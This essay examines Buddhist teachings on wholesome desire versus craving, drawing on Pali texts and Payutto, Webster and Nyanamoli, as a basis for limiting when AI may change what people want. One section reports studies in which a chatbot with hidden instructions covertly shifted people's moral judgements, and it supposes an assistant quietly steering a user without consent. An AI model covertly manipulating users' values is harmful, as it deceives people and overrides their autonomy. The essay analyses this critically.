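# Wholesome desire and craving in Buddhism as a limit on how AI may change what people want

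## The proposal and the background it needs

Buddhism is a family of religious and philosophical traditions that go back to the Buddha, who taught in northern India about 2,500 years ago. Buddhists hold that people suffer because of a particular kind of wanting, called *taṇhā* in Pali, the language of the oldest complete Buddhist canon, and usually translated as "craving". Many people now talk every day with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can alter what they want, and the makers of those systems have to decide when, if ever, a system may do that on purpose. One answer, based on this doctrine, would be to let a system try only where the person already has a good wish to be freer of craving.

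Suppose a woman called Lena buys clothes online most evenings, and she asks her AI assistant to help her stop wanting to. A spending cap or a block on the shopping sites would not be enough, because she would still want to buy clothes. Lena's desire to stop wanting this is what philosophers call a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. An assistant that does as she asks is trying to change what a person wants, which in most other circumstances would look like manipulation.

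### Suffering, craving and clinging

The Pali word *dukkha*, usually translated as "suffering", covers more than pain. In his first discourse, as translated in the Pali Study Group's *The first discourse*, the Buddha counts as suffering birth, ageing, illness and death, having to live with what one dislikes, losing what one likes, and not getting what one wants. He sums these up as the "five aggregates subject to clinging", meaning body and mind so far as a person holds on to them as their own. Buddhists also apply the word to pleasant things, because pleasant things do not last. Lena's evenings count as *dukkha* even if nothing bad happens to her, since the pleasure wears off after each parcel comes and she starts looking again.

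The Buddha goes on to name craving as the origin of suffering, and he divides it into three kinds. A bilingual edition of the same discourse, the *Dhammacakkapavattana Sutta* (2022), gives the Pali terms. Lena likes the look and feel of new clothes and wants more of both, which is craving for sensual pleasure (*kāma-taṇhā*). Craving for existence (*bhava-taṇhā*) is wanting to be or remain someone. The Thai scholar-monk P. A. Payutto, in *Buddhadhamma*'s chapter *The Buddhist Teachings on Desire*, explains it as craving for the importance and stability of the self. Lena has it if she buys clothes to keep being the well-dressed one at work. Craving for non-existence (*vibhava-taṇhā*) can be a wish to die, but it also includes the milder wish to be rid of oneself as one is now. Lena has it if she buys clothes because she cannot stand how she looks.

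Buddhists explain how craving arises through a chain of conditions called dependent origination, which includes feeling, craving and clinging. Feeling (*vedanā*) here means only the pleasantness, unpleasantness or neutrality of an experience, not a more complex emotion such as anger or hope. Craving arises from feeling. Clinging (*upādāna*) arises from craving, when a passing want becomes something a person holds on to and builds on. Lena gets home tired, and the tiredness is unpleasant. She wants the unpleasantness to end, and she sees a coat. Within a few minutes she feels that she needs the coat and that it suits the sort of person she is, and giving it up would now feel like a loss.

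Payutto describes the reaction to feeling as automatic and rooted in ignorance. But understanding can break the link between feeling and craving, whatever the feeling is. In one of his examples, a person is charmed by a melodious sound until they learn that it is an alarm. In Buddhist terms, if an assistant could help Lena at all, it would have to help her break that link.

Some interpreters hold that there is also a good kind of wanting. Payutto calls it *chanda*, a wholesome desire that arises from understanding and aims at what is truly beneficial. The Pali texts also use the word for bad wanting.

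### How AI comes into it

Companies were trying to shape Lena's desires long before she asked an assistant for help. Gold (2023) argues in *Is Advertising a Problem for Buddhism?* that targeted advertising generates craving, and that its designers intend it to take over the self-control on which Buddhist practice depends. The Buddhist philosopher Peter Hershock (2025) similarly complains in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI* that AI platforms shape who people become through "algorithmically reinforced craving".

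Unlike an advertisement, an assistant is something people talk to, often daily, about whatever is on their minds. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which around a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults report using AI every day. So it matters whether conversation alone can change what people value and want.

A chatbot can change people's moral judgements when somebody intends it to. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then had them discuss some of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to shift their ratings. For acts that people had first judged strictly, the average rating fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and to 6.8 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing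 than a neutral one. A weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people give them twice. The comparison cases already started near the middle, so drift could explain the result. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation.

People's values can also shift when nobody asks for a change. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 US adults advise strangers on real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. The models' instructions named no values and forbade recommendations. Even so, participants who talked with a model then favored personal over social values more than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's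 scale. The change was mostly in values such as achievement and power. It was small and had almost disappeared by the next task.

Lena's case involves many evenings, and the best evidence on repeated use comes from a 28-day trial that Shi, Fang and colleagues ran with OpenAI (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 2026). They had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. No group went without AI, so the overall rise could have other causes. But the researchers assigned topics at random, and the preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people who talked about personal matters, while it fell by 1.2 among those who kept to impersonal ones. These are survey answers, and people may not act on them.

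None of the three teams measured craving, and a moral rating or a choice of confidant is quite different from a nightly urge to shop. Still, an assistant that talks with Lena about herself every evening may well affect some of what she wants, whatever its makers intended. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, call preventing such influence "an implausible goal". If they are right, a rule that forbade AI to affect desires at all would forbid assistants, so a usable rule has to concern what an AI *works* to change. A harder case is a company that notices its assistant is making users want something, finds this good for business and leaves the assistant as it is. The company could then hardly defend itself by saying that nobody intended the effect.

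### The proposal and its four premises

The proposal is that an AI may work to change a user's desires only on the basis of the user's own wholesome desire to be less driven by craving. It is a reconstruction. The parts come from Buddhist writers, from moral philosophy and from research on AI influence, and putting them together into one rule is a further step. It needs four premises:

1. Wholesome desire differs in kind from craving.
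2. The wish to be free of craving can be wholesome desire.
3. Acting on that wish with the person's consent is not paternalism.
4. An AI can recognise the wish reliably enough.

The proposal fails if any one of them is false. If wholesome desire is just craving for more respectable objects, then an assistant that weakens Lena's urge to shop and strengthens her wish to live simply has swapped one craving for another, and there is no longer a reason for the rule to favour her request over any other. The proposal also fails if wholesome desire and craving do differ, but people can wish to be free of craving only out of craving. This is a real worry, because craving for non-existence is itself a wish to be rid of something, and Lena may be asking out of self-disgust.

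Paternalism means interfering with someone, or overriding their judgement, for their own good and without their consent. The defence against that charge is that Lena asked, but she has primarily an aspiration, a wish of her own to become different. An aspiration is a state of mind, whereas consent is a permission that one person communicates to another and that makes an otherwise wrongful act permissible. People often wish they were different without giving anyone permission to change them.

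An assistant also has to judge Lena's motive from her typed words and perhaps a record of her purchases. The same sentence could come from a considered wish to be freer, a bad mood after a credit card bill, or a mixture of the two, and the proposal treats these differently.

The premises are different kinds of claims, so support for one does little to support the others. Whether wholesome desire differs from craving, and whether it can include the wish to be free of craving, are questions about Buddhist doctrine and the mind. The premise about paternalism is a claim in moral philosophy that someone with no interest in Buddhism could accept. Only testing can establish whether an AI recognises anything reliably.

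### Three readings of "only"

"Act only on the user's aspiration" can mean three things, and an argument for one of them is easily mistaken for an argument for another.

In ordinary English, "only" marks a necessary condition, so the AI must not start without the aspiration. A writer for the Buddhist website Buddhistdoor imagines programming an AI to go by what people should do instead of what they want, so that it keeps suggestions of sweets away from someone who has been searching for them. Such a system might do people good, but if its purpose is to wean them off sweets and they never wished to be weaned, this condition alone rules it out. The condition also rules out an AI that works to make Lena want more clothes, and therefore a good part of targeted advertising. Taken literally, it may be too strict, because the assistant would have to decline if Lena, with no thought of craving, asked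 for help in coming to enjoy running.

The word "only" does not make the aspiration a sufficient condition, though some people will read it that way and conclude that the AI may go ahead once the aspiration is there. Suppose Lena never asks for help, but remarks while chasing a refund that she wishes she cared less about clothes, and from then on the assistant quietly steers her away from them. If the aspiration were sufficient, this would be permissible. It should not be, at least without much more argument, because Lena has not consented to it. A company could easily adopt this reading anyway by pointing to what the customer said she wanted.

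The aspiration can also limit how far the change may go. Lena asked about buying clothes in the evening. An assistant that traced the habit to her wish to impress colleagues might go on to weaken that wish, then her ambition, then her attachment to the job, and each step could plausibly count as reducing craving. On this reading, the assistant may not go beyond what she aspires to change. But aspirations change. After a month of these conversations, Lena may well want to be free of much more than shopping, and if the assistant has brought that about, it has expanded what it is allowed to change.

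Together, the necessary condition and the limit form a cautious rule that still allows a consent requirement. This version of the proposal is the most likely to be true.

### The nearest precedent

The closest published work to this proposal is *From an attention economy to an ecology of attending* (Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues, 2024), a manifesto with more than fifty signatories, including Hershock. The signatories criticize the attention economy, the business of capturing people's attention and selling it, and they think its usual critics do not go far enough. Their example is a European Parliament resolution of December 2023 on addictive design, which defends consumers' autonomy and free choice. In their view, such critics do not question the promise that everything good is a click away, and object only that the technology fails to keep it. The signatories want technology that helps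 alleviate suffering.

That aim takes motivation, so the 2024 text denies that Buddhism opposes all desire. It distinguishes *taṇhā*, the reflex to chase what seems pleasant and flee what does not, from *chanda*, the desire for a lasting happiness that goes with a mindful, moral and wise life. It applies this distinction to the design of technology, including AI, and the published version, *Beyond the attention economy, towards an ecology of attending* (2025), keeps the passage. Both versions end with three questions for designers: how technology can help people see that they depend on one another and on their surroundings, how it can make them aware of the moral framework they already live by, and how it can replace a self-centred framework with one that attends to suffering. The 2024 text adds that "we do not really know" the answers.

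None of the three questions is about the user's permission. Replacing someone's moral framework is also a far larger task than helping Lena with her evenings. The signatories might dislike the proposal because it makes everything depend on one person's wish, and they see the focus on individual choice as a flaw in the existing criticism.

Others have come close to this proposal. In *The Attention Economy and the Right to Attention*, Fortney (2025) draws on Buddhist texts to argue that people have a right to more than freedom from distraction. Bombaerts and colleagues interpret the additional part of this right as a claim on society for help in strengthening one's attention, which is closer to what Lena is asking for. Kanwal and Tran, who do not draw on Buddhism, use meta-preferences (preferences about how one's preferences may change) as formal limits on what an AI may do to a person. In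 *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?*, Travagnin (2026) observes that Buddhists have mostly used AI and have put much less effort into shaping it.

The manifesto has only a few sentences on the distinction between wholesome desire and craving, which the proposal depends on. Bombaerts and colleagues credit the distinction to a 2010 book by the Buddhist monk Ajahn Sucitto and give each kind of desire a separate Pali word. The Pali texts don't match words to kinds of desire so neatly.

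## What chanda and taṇhā mean in the Pali texts

The word *chanda* occurs in Pali texts composed centuries apart, and its meaning becomes more clearly defined over time. The oldest material is mostly in the discourses (*suttas*), which record the Buddha's teaching. There, *chanda* can be something to get rid of or something to cultivate. The Abhidhamma, another division of the canon, consists of later definitions and lists of mental states. Most of the commentaries are later still, from around the fifth century CE.

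### One word for opposite things

*Kāmacchanda*, desire for sense pleasures, is usually listed first among the five hindrances, mental states that keep the mind from settling in meditation. Lena would experience it if she sat down to meditate and began thinking about coats. Payutto, in *Buddhadhamma*, equates it with *kāma-taṇhā*, craving for sensual pleasure. In this sense, *chanda* and *taṇhā* can even be used interchangeably. In one discourse, craving leads to seeking, and seeking to acquisition. In another, comparable passage, *chanda* takes the place of craving.

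*Chanda* can have its bad sense without a companion word such as *kāma*. The Buddha tells a village headman that *chanda* is the root of all suffering, which is nearly what he says of craving in the second noble truth. In that conversation, *chanda* includes a man's love for his wife and children, so the bad sense covers much more than greed for possessions.

Yet nobody can follow the Buddhist path without *chanda*. The Noble Eightfold Path, the Buddha's training for ending suffering, includes right effort, which has four parts. A monk generates *chanda* to prevent unwholesome states, to abandon those that have arisen, to bring about wholesome states, and to maintain and develop those he already has. *Chanda* is also the first of the four bases of success (*iddhipāda*) on which a meditator builds concentration, followed by energy, mind and investigation. David Webster, in *The Philosophy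 of Desire in the Buddhist Pali Canon* (2005), notes that these four were believed to give monks psychic powers such as flight and invisibility, as well as spiritual progress. People who believed this are unlikely to have seen all desire as a weakness.

The Buddha tells the headman that suffering is *chandamūlaka* ("rooted in desire"). He uses the same compound elsewhere, when he tells his monks how to answer if followers of other teachers ask what all things are rooted in. Nine more statements follow, about attention, mindfulness and wisdom among other things, ending with all things culminating in *nibbāna*, the liberation that Buddhists aim for. Payutto argues that *chanda* cannot be anything bad here, because the ten statements together describe Buddhist practice. That seems right, but it doesn't show that *chanda* is good here. The commentators take "all things" to mean everything that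 arises from conditions, which would include anger and greed, and a neutral sense of "desire" fits that best. Only the later sub-commentators narrow the statement to wholesome things.

European translators hid much of this variety. Caroline Rhys Davids, in *On the Will in Buddhism* (1898), compared their versions with the Pali and found that they had used "desire" for seventeen Pali words. These words mean things like thirst, grasping and lust, and none means desire in the ordinary sense. One translator had used "desire" even for words meaning stickiness and arrogance. Critics who could not read Pali then concluded that Buddhists want to suppress all desire. Rhys Davids replied that nobody can make progress towards the Buddhist ideal without cultivating desire and will.

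Rhys Davids also thought that the Pali authors, unlike the translators, were careful to mark bad desire, either by choosing a special word or by adding a qualifier, as when *chanda* becomes *chandarāga*, desire with lust. The only partial exception she knew of was a legal use, in which *chanda* means a judge's partiality. She was right about the translators, but the Pali authors were less consistent than she believed. The Buddha's words to the headman are a much plainer exception, since he calls *chanda* the root of suffering without any qualifier.

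### How later writers sorted the senses

The commentators distinguish three senses of *chanda*. Desire as craving (*taṇhā-chanda*) means the same as craving. Desire to act (*kattukamyatā-chanda*) is the readiness to do something, and is close in meaning to effort. Desire for wholesome qualities (*kusaladhamma-chanda*) is a wish for what is good or true. Lena's desire for a coat is craving, while a desire to become more generous would be a desire for wholesome qualities. Desire to act can go with either, since she needs it both to place an order and to cancel one.

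The commentators mostly use "desire to act" in a good sense and merge it with desire for wholesome qualities. The full phrase "desire for wholesome qualities" is rare in the discourses. Payutto cites one discourse that uses it, in a list of six things seldom found in the world that also includes the appearance of a Buddha.

He thinks the habit of merging the two senses probably began with the *Vibhaṅga*, a book of the Abhidhamma. Its compilers define *chanda* in the phrase "generates *chanda*", from the account of right effort, as *chando chandikatā kattukamyatā kusalo dhammachando*. Payutto translates this as "delight, aspiration, desire to act, or wholesome love of truth". Webster instead attaches *kusalo* ("wholesome") to the desire to act, which gives "desire to act skilfully, desire for Dhamma", the Dhamma being the Buddha's teaching. Payutto's version fits the grammar better, because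 *kusalo* is masculine and agrees with *dhammachando*, while *kattukamyatā* is feminine. So the compilers don't label the desire to act as good or bad. They also define the word only as it occurs in right effort and, in a second passage, in the bases of success. Both are accounts of Buddhist practice, where a good meaning is to be expected, so the definition is weak evidence of what the word means in general.

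The *Vibhaṅga* also has a very long list of expressions for greed (*lobha*). It includes many kinds of craving but not *chanda*, which gives some support to a contrast between *chanda* and *taṇhā*. But the list is not a reliable guide to good and bad vocabulary, because it includes words with respectable uses elsewhere, such as *āsā* ("wish"). Webster points to a discourse in which a friendly spirit called Janavasabha uses *āsā* to tell the Buddha that he hopes to become a once-returner, someone who will be reborn in this world only once more.

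Abhidhamma writers treat each state of mind as a bundle of mental factors that arise and pass away together, and they eventually classified *chanda* as an ethically variable factor. The *Abhidhammattha Saṅgaha*, a twelfth-century handbook, lists thirteen such factors. Seven are present in every state of mind, and six, including *chanda*, energy and determination, only in some. Webster quotes two modern commentators, Bhikkhu Bodhi and U Rewata Dhamma, who explain that an ethically variable factor takes its moral quality from the others that arise with it.

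*Chanda* in this technical sense is a minimal notion, which the fifth-century commentator Buddhaghosa compares to the mind stretching out a hand towards an object. If Lena's mind reaches for a coat and greed is present, the whole state is unwholesome, including the *chanda* in it. The state and its *chanda* are wholesome if generosity is present instead and she wants the coat for a friend who is cold. *Chanda* can also accompany anger, which greed never does, so it cannot be a mild form of greed. On the Abhidhamma account, craving counts as greed and is therefore always unwholesome, whereas *chanda* can be either wholesome or unwholesome.

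This account does not yet include a way to tell which factors are present. Webster complains that Bodhi and Rewata Dhamma say relatively little about what determines this in a particular case.

### Payutto's two-word convention

Payutto recognizes all these senses and proposes to simplify them. He writes in *Buddhadhamma* that *chanda*, in its broadest sense, covers every form of human desire. But most students of Buddhism already know bad *chanda* as *taṇhā*, so they can use that word for it. Desire to act usually has a good sense, so he groups it with desire for wholesome qualities. This leaves *chanda* to mean wholesome desire.

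He rightly presents this as a recommendation about how to talk. He also admits that no single passage clearly lists all three senses of *chanda*, so readers have to piece together from different commentaries even the threefold scheme he starts from.

He does have precedents for using just two terms. When the commentators contrast two kinds of desire, they most often distinguish desire as craving from the desire to act. In two commentaries, they also divide *patthanā* ("longing") into longing with *taṇhā* and longing with *chanda*. Their example of longing with *taṇhā* is a verse about a man who is agitated over whatever he fixes his attention on. Their examples of longing with *chanda* are the Buddha urging his monks to long for safety and his description of a monk still in training who longs for liberation.

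Payutto did not invent the contrast between the words chanda and taṇhā on their own. But the commentators who drew it worked many centuries after the Buddha, and they used it to clarify a third word that was just as ambiguous. They seem to have cared more about the two kinds of wanting than about what to call them.

The convention is convenient, but it can mislead people who go on to read the discourses. A reader who has learned that *chanda* means wholesome desire will think, on reaching the conversation with the headman, that the Buddha is blaming suffering on wholesome desire.

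### Whether the object decides

Webster treats *chanda* as a general word for desire, whether good, bad or neutral. He therefore needs another way to tell good desire from bad. The obvious candidate is the object of the desire, so that wanting liberation would be good and wanting a cigarette would be bad.

He rejects this for two reasons. First, people can want the same thing in different ways, as when someone in acute pain and someone looking for a good time both want the same drug. Second, a person has to let go of even the desire for *nibbāna*, the best possible object, in order to reach it. He finds the same lesson in a discourse where craving leads to *chanda* mixed with passion, which leads through possessiveness and avarice to the guarding of property. He argues that the damage there comes from the type of *chanda*, not from the thing a person wants. A grasping desire differs from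 a calm wish for the same thing. On this view, Lena could crave a simple life in much the same way as she craves coats.

In *Desire To End Desire*, the contemporary monk Ajahn Nyanamoli Thero agrees that *chanda* can be wholesome or unwholesome. He says this depends on what a person directs it towards, which is almost the explanation that Webster rejects. *Chanda* for sense pleasures is unwholesome, while *chanda* for freedom from them can get someone to start practising. He compares the latter to a sick person's wish to get well, which makes them look for a doctor and keep taking the medicine.

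Some discourses support Nyanamoli here. In one, the Buddha says that people who are subject to birth and ageing search ignobly when they seek things that are also subject to birth and ageing, and nobly when they seek what is free of them. Webster concedes that only the object separates the two searches. His case is therefore strongest as the modest claim that the object matters but a good object is not enough to make a desire good.

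Nyanamoli also disagrees with Payutto about what craving is. Payutto treats bad *chanda* and craving as the same thing. Nyanamoli describes *chanda* as an active interest that a person can cultivate or neglect, and craving as something subtler, a resistance to whatever one is feeling now. One wants more of a pleasant feeling, wants a painful one gone, and turns away from a neutral one. On this view, Lena might stop buying clothes and still crave every evening, because she cannot bear being tired. This fits well with the Buddhist idea that craving arises from feeling. But it is a teacher's practical advice, and none of the discourses he quotes distinguishes the two words in this way.

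### Whether craving can be wholesome

*Chanda* can be bad, and Robert Morrison argues in *Three Cheers for Tanha* (2014) that *taṇhā* can be good, and that without it there would be no Buddhas. *Taṇhā* literally means "thirst", which he takes as a metaphor for the condition of everyone who is not yet enlightened. On his reading, such people are always looking for some kind of satisfaction, and this thirst can produce good motives as well as bad ones.

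Morrison's main argument combines two discourses. In one, craving is the cause of all searching. In the other, on the noble and the ignoble search, the Buddha recalls leaving home to look for peace. Morrison reasons that craving must therefore have caused the noble search too. In his account, the future Buddha first looked for satisfaction in family and wealth and did not find it. When he thought about why, the same craving led him to look elsewhere.

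Webster replied to another version of this essay, called *Two Cheers for Taṇhā*. He argues that its case works only if craving is the same as desire in general. If there are other kinds of desire, such as *chanda*, one of them could have started the noble search. He accepts that it is better to grasp after spiritual truth than after the suffering of one's enemies. But he notes that punching one's doctoral supervisor is also better than bombing a canteen full of students, and nobody would give it two cheers just because the alternative is worse.

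The step about searching has another weakness. In the discourse that Morrison relies on, searching leads to acquisition and eventually to people taking up sticks and swords, so "all searching" probably means all searching for things to own. Payutto says that someone without craving would still look for food, because they understand that the body needs it. If he is right, people can search for something without craving it.

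Morrison has better evidence in the *Nettippakaraṇa*, an old manual for interpreting the discourses, which explicitly distinguishes wholesome from unwholesome craving. Unwholesome craving leads to *saṃsāra*, the cycle of rebirth and suffering. Wholesome craving, which is craving for abandoning, helps to gradually end that cycle. Webster found only condemnation of craving in most of the canon, and he calls this passage surprising.

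The manual's example of wholesome craving is that of someone who asks when they will reach the peace that the noble ones have reached, and who grieves at not having reached it yet. The manual calls this craving wholesome because its object is the liberation of the mind, so in this passage the object does determine whether craving is wholesome. Conceit is likewise wholesome if a person relies on it to give up conceit. But near the beginning of the manual, craving comes first in a list of nine basic unwholesome things, with no exception noted. The author evidently thought of craving as bad but allowed for a special case in which it does some good.

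A later commentator judged almost the same case differently. In the discourse he explains, the Buddha's attendant Ānanda says that a person can give up craving by relying on craving. The commentator takes the craving relied on to be the longing to become an arahant, a fully liberated person. He calls this longing unwholesome, but adds that one should pursue it and that it does not lead to rebirth. Morrison finds it odd that a wish for liberation could be unwholesome.

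The two verdicts may not conflict, because "wholesome" can describe either where a state of mind leads or what it is like in itself. The *Nettippakaraṇa* seems to call longing for liberation wholesome because it helps a person towards liberation. The commentator may have been judging the longing itself, which is still a kind of greed even when it is useful. Webster defines whatever moves a person towards *nibbāna* as wholesome, so he has to allow that some craving is wholesome. He considers such craving only barely wholesome, and expects people to need to abandon it, or turn it into something better, fairly soon.

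Other evidence for good craving is weaker than it looks. One discourse lists *nirodha-taṇhā*, craving for cessation, which some scholars have read as a noble craving for *nibbāna* because "cessation" is also a word for the end of suffering. But Webster shows that the *Vibhaṅga* defines it in exactly the same terms as craving for non-existence, as passion together with the view that a self comes to an end.

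### A distinction without a fixed vocabulary

The Pali word for a desire does not always show whether the desire is good or bad. *Taṇhā* is bad almost everywhere, but *chanda* is good or bad depending on the passage. Even *rāga*, "passion", which Buddhists count among the three fires that keep people suffering, has an exception. In one discourse, passion for the Buddha's teaching keeps a monk from full liberation in this life, but he then has a high rebirth in which he is sure to attain it.

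The distinction between kinds of wanting does not depend on these words. The Buddha tells his monks both to end craving and to generate a desire to abandon unwholesome states. The simplest reading is that this desire is not craving, but craving might also be useful up to a point and then lead to its own end, as the *Nettippakaraṇa* suggests.

Better evidence would come from people who have no craving left. If they still want anything, then some wanting is not craving. Webster thinks arahants and the Buddha can still have *chanda* at times, since compassion moves them to teach. Nyanamoli holds that when a person has fully developed the wholesome, the desire for it goes too, and he describes the result as freedom from *chanda* altogether. These views are compatible if he means only *chanda* for the person's own progress. If he means all *chanda*, then wholesome desire never remains after craving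 ends, and it is harder to be sure that the two are separate.

Webster finds two ideas in the canon, that there are two fundamentally different types of desire and that people can gradually transform bad desire into good, and he does not decide between them. If the second is right, Lena's wish to be freer could be a refined form of the same wanting she has for coats, and the proposal's first premise, that wholesome desire differs in kind from craving, would be too strong. If there are two types, the premise holds, but Webster warns that the difference is hard to see from outside the person, which is the only view an AI assistant would have.

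## How wholesome desire is told apart from craving

The Pali words do not settle whether a particular want is craving, so anyone who needs to know has to examine the want itself. The fullest set of tests is in Payutto's *Buddhadhamma*. He does not collect them in one place, and he devised one of them for love between people, but they amount to five questions about a desire:

1. **Reflection.** Did it arise from wise reflection, or from an automatic reaction to a feeling?
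2. **Direct result.** Does the person want what the action itself brings about, or a reward attached to the action?
3. **Self.** Does the desire serve a sense of self?
4. **Survival.** Would it last if the pleasure and the boost to oneself disappeared?
5. **Completion.** Does it end once the person has done what they set out to do, or does the person have to give it up?

### Reflection or reaction

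Wise reflection (*yoniso manasikāra*) is careful attention to causes, purposes and consequences. The Pali commentators say it is the cause of wholesome desire. Payutto illustrates it with two boys who hear a radio for the first time and both like the sound. One wants more of the pleasure and imagines how popular a radio would make him. He pesters his parents to buy one, and thinks about stealing one if they refuse. The other wonders how the machine makes sounds and what people could use it for, so he asks a technician, and he may end up wanting to build one.

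The boys start from the same pleasant feeling, so a desire that begins with pleasure can be either craving or wholesome. It is craving if the boy goes straight from the feeling to wanting more of it, and wholesome if he stops to find out about the thing that pleased him.

To pass this test, a person has to consider whether the thing is worth wanting and be willing to drop the desire if it is not. Reasoning about how to get it is not enough, however long and accurate the reasoning is, because a boy working out how to steal a radio can do that too. Payutto observes that as people become wiser, their craving becomes subtler and gets intertwined with their wisdom.

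He thinks people whose desire passes the test as wholesome can still act badly if they have not understood enough.

### Direct results and attached rewards

In one of Payutto's examples, Sarah sees a dirty floor, wants the house to be clean and picks up a broom. She enjoys both the sweeping and the clean floor. Harry does not care about cleanliness, but he sweeps when his mother promises him sweets. He does not enjoy it, and she may have to watch him to make sure he does it properly. A clean floor is the direct result of sweeping, whereas Harry gets sweets only because his mother promised them. If she gave him the sweets for nothing, he would stop sweeping.

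Payutto gives the example of Mr. Gully, a janitor who earns $300 a month. His cleaning causes a clean building, and his salary comes from an agreement, though most people would say that the cleaning causes the salary. Payutto's evidence is that some people clean buildings without being paid, while most people who earn a salary do other work. If Mr. Gully wants only the money, he has a reason to do the work badly, or to steal if he cannot wait for payday. His employer then has to pay a supervisor to check on him. If he also wants the building to be clean, he has a reason to sweep that does not depend on his pay.

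Someone who works for money may not be acting from craving. Mr. Gully may want his salary to feed his children, and Payutto regards looking for food by honest means as a responsibility, even for monks. So the test has to include why a person wants the reward.

Eating is a more complicated case because Payutto finds three motives for it: hunger, craving and wholesome desire. Hunger is a morally neutral bodily signal that even arahants feel. People who eat from craving eat for flavour, so they eat too much when the food is delicious and too little when it is dull. A starving person may also crave survival itself, and look for food in a panic and without scruple. Wholesome desire is a wish for a healthy body. It comes from considering what eating is for, and it leads people to eat just enough. Payutto counts nourishment as the direct result of eating and flavour as a kind of bribe that gets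 people to feed the body.

The argument is weaker here because the flavour of a meal, unlike Harry's sweets or Mr. Gully's salary, doesn't depend on a bargain. Flavour follows from eating at least as directly as nourishment does, and sooner. So "direct result" must mean something like "what the action is properly for", and the test works only among people who agree on what the action is for. Hardly anyone disputes what sweeping is for, but Lena could reasonably say that clothes are partly for enjoyment.

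### The sense of self

Payutto's most explicit criterion is that a desire is craving if it involves seeking pleasant sensations or protecting, strengthening or undermining a fixed sense of self. This differs from selfishness in the everyday sense. People can have a wholesome desire for their own health if they want their organs to work well, much as a walker might be glad to see a great tree thriving. Parents can also crave high social position for their child because they want to share in the prestige.

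The object of a desire is not enough to show whether it is wholesome or craving. Payutto says that people often crave good things. Someone may want to be a good person in order to be honoured and praised, or want to reach the first stage of liberation in order to surpass ordinary people. He classes such wants as craving for existence. He denies that people can have a wholesome desire to do wrong, though this is partly because of how he defines wholesome desire. A harmful aim therefore suggests either craving or a mistake.

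His example of two medical students shows that it can take a long time to tell wholesome desire from craving. One student chooses medicine because doctors get rich. If he wants nothing else, he may do the minimum or drop out. If he also wants to be a respected doctor, he will study hard, since respected doctors have to know a great deal, and he may come to love medicine along the way. He may still look for the best-paid and most prominent post. The other student has seen people fall ill because of how and where they live, and she wants to help them. If her motive lasts, she will choose the job in which she can do most for people's health, without much thought for money or fame.

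An examiner could easily miss the difference between these two for years, because both work hard and pass. It becomes visible when they choose jobs, because until then the same work served both the good they could do and the rewards they could get.

### Whether the desire would survive

Payutto offers a test for telling lovingkindness (*mettā*), the wish for others to be well, from love that is a form of craving. The test is to ask whether you would still love and value someone who no longer gave you pleasure or made you feel secure. His everyday standard is the love of parents, who keep supporting a child everyone else has abandoned.

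The test can be extended from love to other desires, but it then has to specify which pleasure is taken away. Sarah enjoys sweeping, and Payutto thinks such enjoyment belongs to wholesome desire. If sweeping began to make her miserable, she might well stop, but that would not show that she had been craving all along. A fair test would take away only the pleasure that a person is acting *for*, and applying it requires already knowing a good deal about the person's motive.

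If a desire would survive the loss of its rewards, the person has enough wholesome desire to keep going without them, but may crave them as well. Parents' love, for example, would outlast any benefit to themselves, yet Payutto says that craving usually taints it, as when parents cannot judge fairly between their own child and someone else's.

### Completion or abandonment

Payutto says both kinds of desire should end, but in different ways. People should give up craving as soon as it arises. They should act on a wholesome desire until they achieve its aim, and then it ends by itself. He cites a conversation in which Ānanda questions a visitor, who agrees that he had wanted to come to the monastery and that this desire subsided when he arrived.

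Buying a coat also ends the wish for that coat, so the test has to look at what happens next. Payutto's rule for craving is that the more pleasure people get, the more they do to get it, and they are never finished. Someone who eats for health is finished when they have had enough. Lena's shopping is craving by this test, since she starts looking again after each parcel.

The completion test works better for particular tasks than for lifelong aims. The Buddha is an awkward case because the texts credit him with "unremitting wholesome desire" to help others. His desire could pass the test if each act of helping counts as complete and he continued only because there was always someone else to help, but a collector could defend buying coat after coat in much the same way.

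### Rival criteria

In 1959, the philosopher A. J. Bahm defined *chanda* as desiring what one will attain and no more, and craving as desiring more than that. This definition has some appeal because people do suffer from the gap between what they want and what they get, and because one can apply it without examining motives.

His criterion classifies Payutto's cases the wrong way round. Harry wants sweets and his mother keeps her promise, so he wants no more than he will get and does not count as craving. The student who wants everyone to be healthy will never see that happen, so she counts as craving. Harry's desire would also become craving if his mother broke her word, even though his motive would be the same.

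A more generous reading is that wholesome desire goes with realistic expectations, and Payutto would accept that. He says people who act from wholesome desire do not suffer when they fail, because they understand that results depend on causes and obstacles. But he treats this calm as an effect of wholesome desire, not its definition.

Alwood (2025), in *Epicurus and the Buddha on Desire*, compares the Buddha with Epicurus, a Greek philosopher who taught around 300 BCE that the best life is free of pain and anxiety. Epicurus divided desires into those that are natural and necessary, such as the desire for food, those that are natural but unnecessary, such as the desire for fine food, and groundless ones, such as the desire for fame. Alwood thinks both men advised people to get rid of some desires and keep others because craving and clinging lead to ways of living that make most people unhappy.

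A reader can accept this without holding any Buddhist view about the self, which is an advantage over Payutto's tests. It may also be more lenient, because if harm is what makes a desire bad, a little vanity in Lena's wish to stop shopping would matter only if it made her life worse.

Alwood also separates craving from clinging, two things that scholars of Buddhism often conflate. The distinction is useful because people can hold on too tightly to a desire that began well. Payutto describes good people who torment themselves by asking why their monastery is not as tidy as another, or why a pupil has not improved after so much help. He explains this as craving that follows a wholesome desire, and calls it a form of suffering peculiar to the virtuous. Someone who applied the five tests only once, when the desire first arose, could easily miss this craving.

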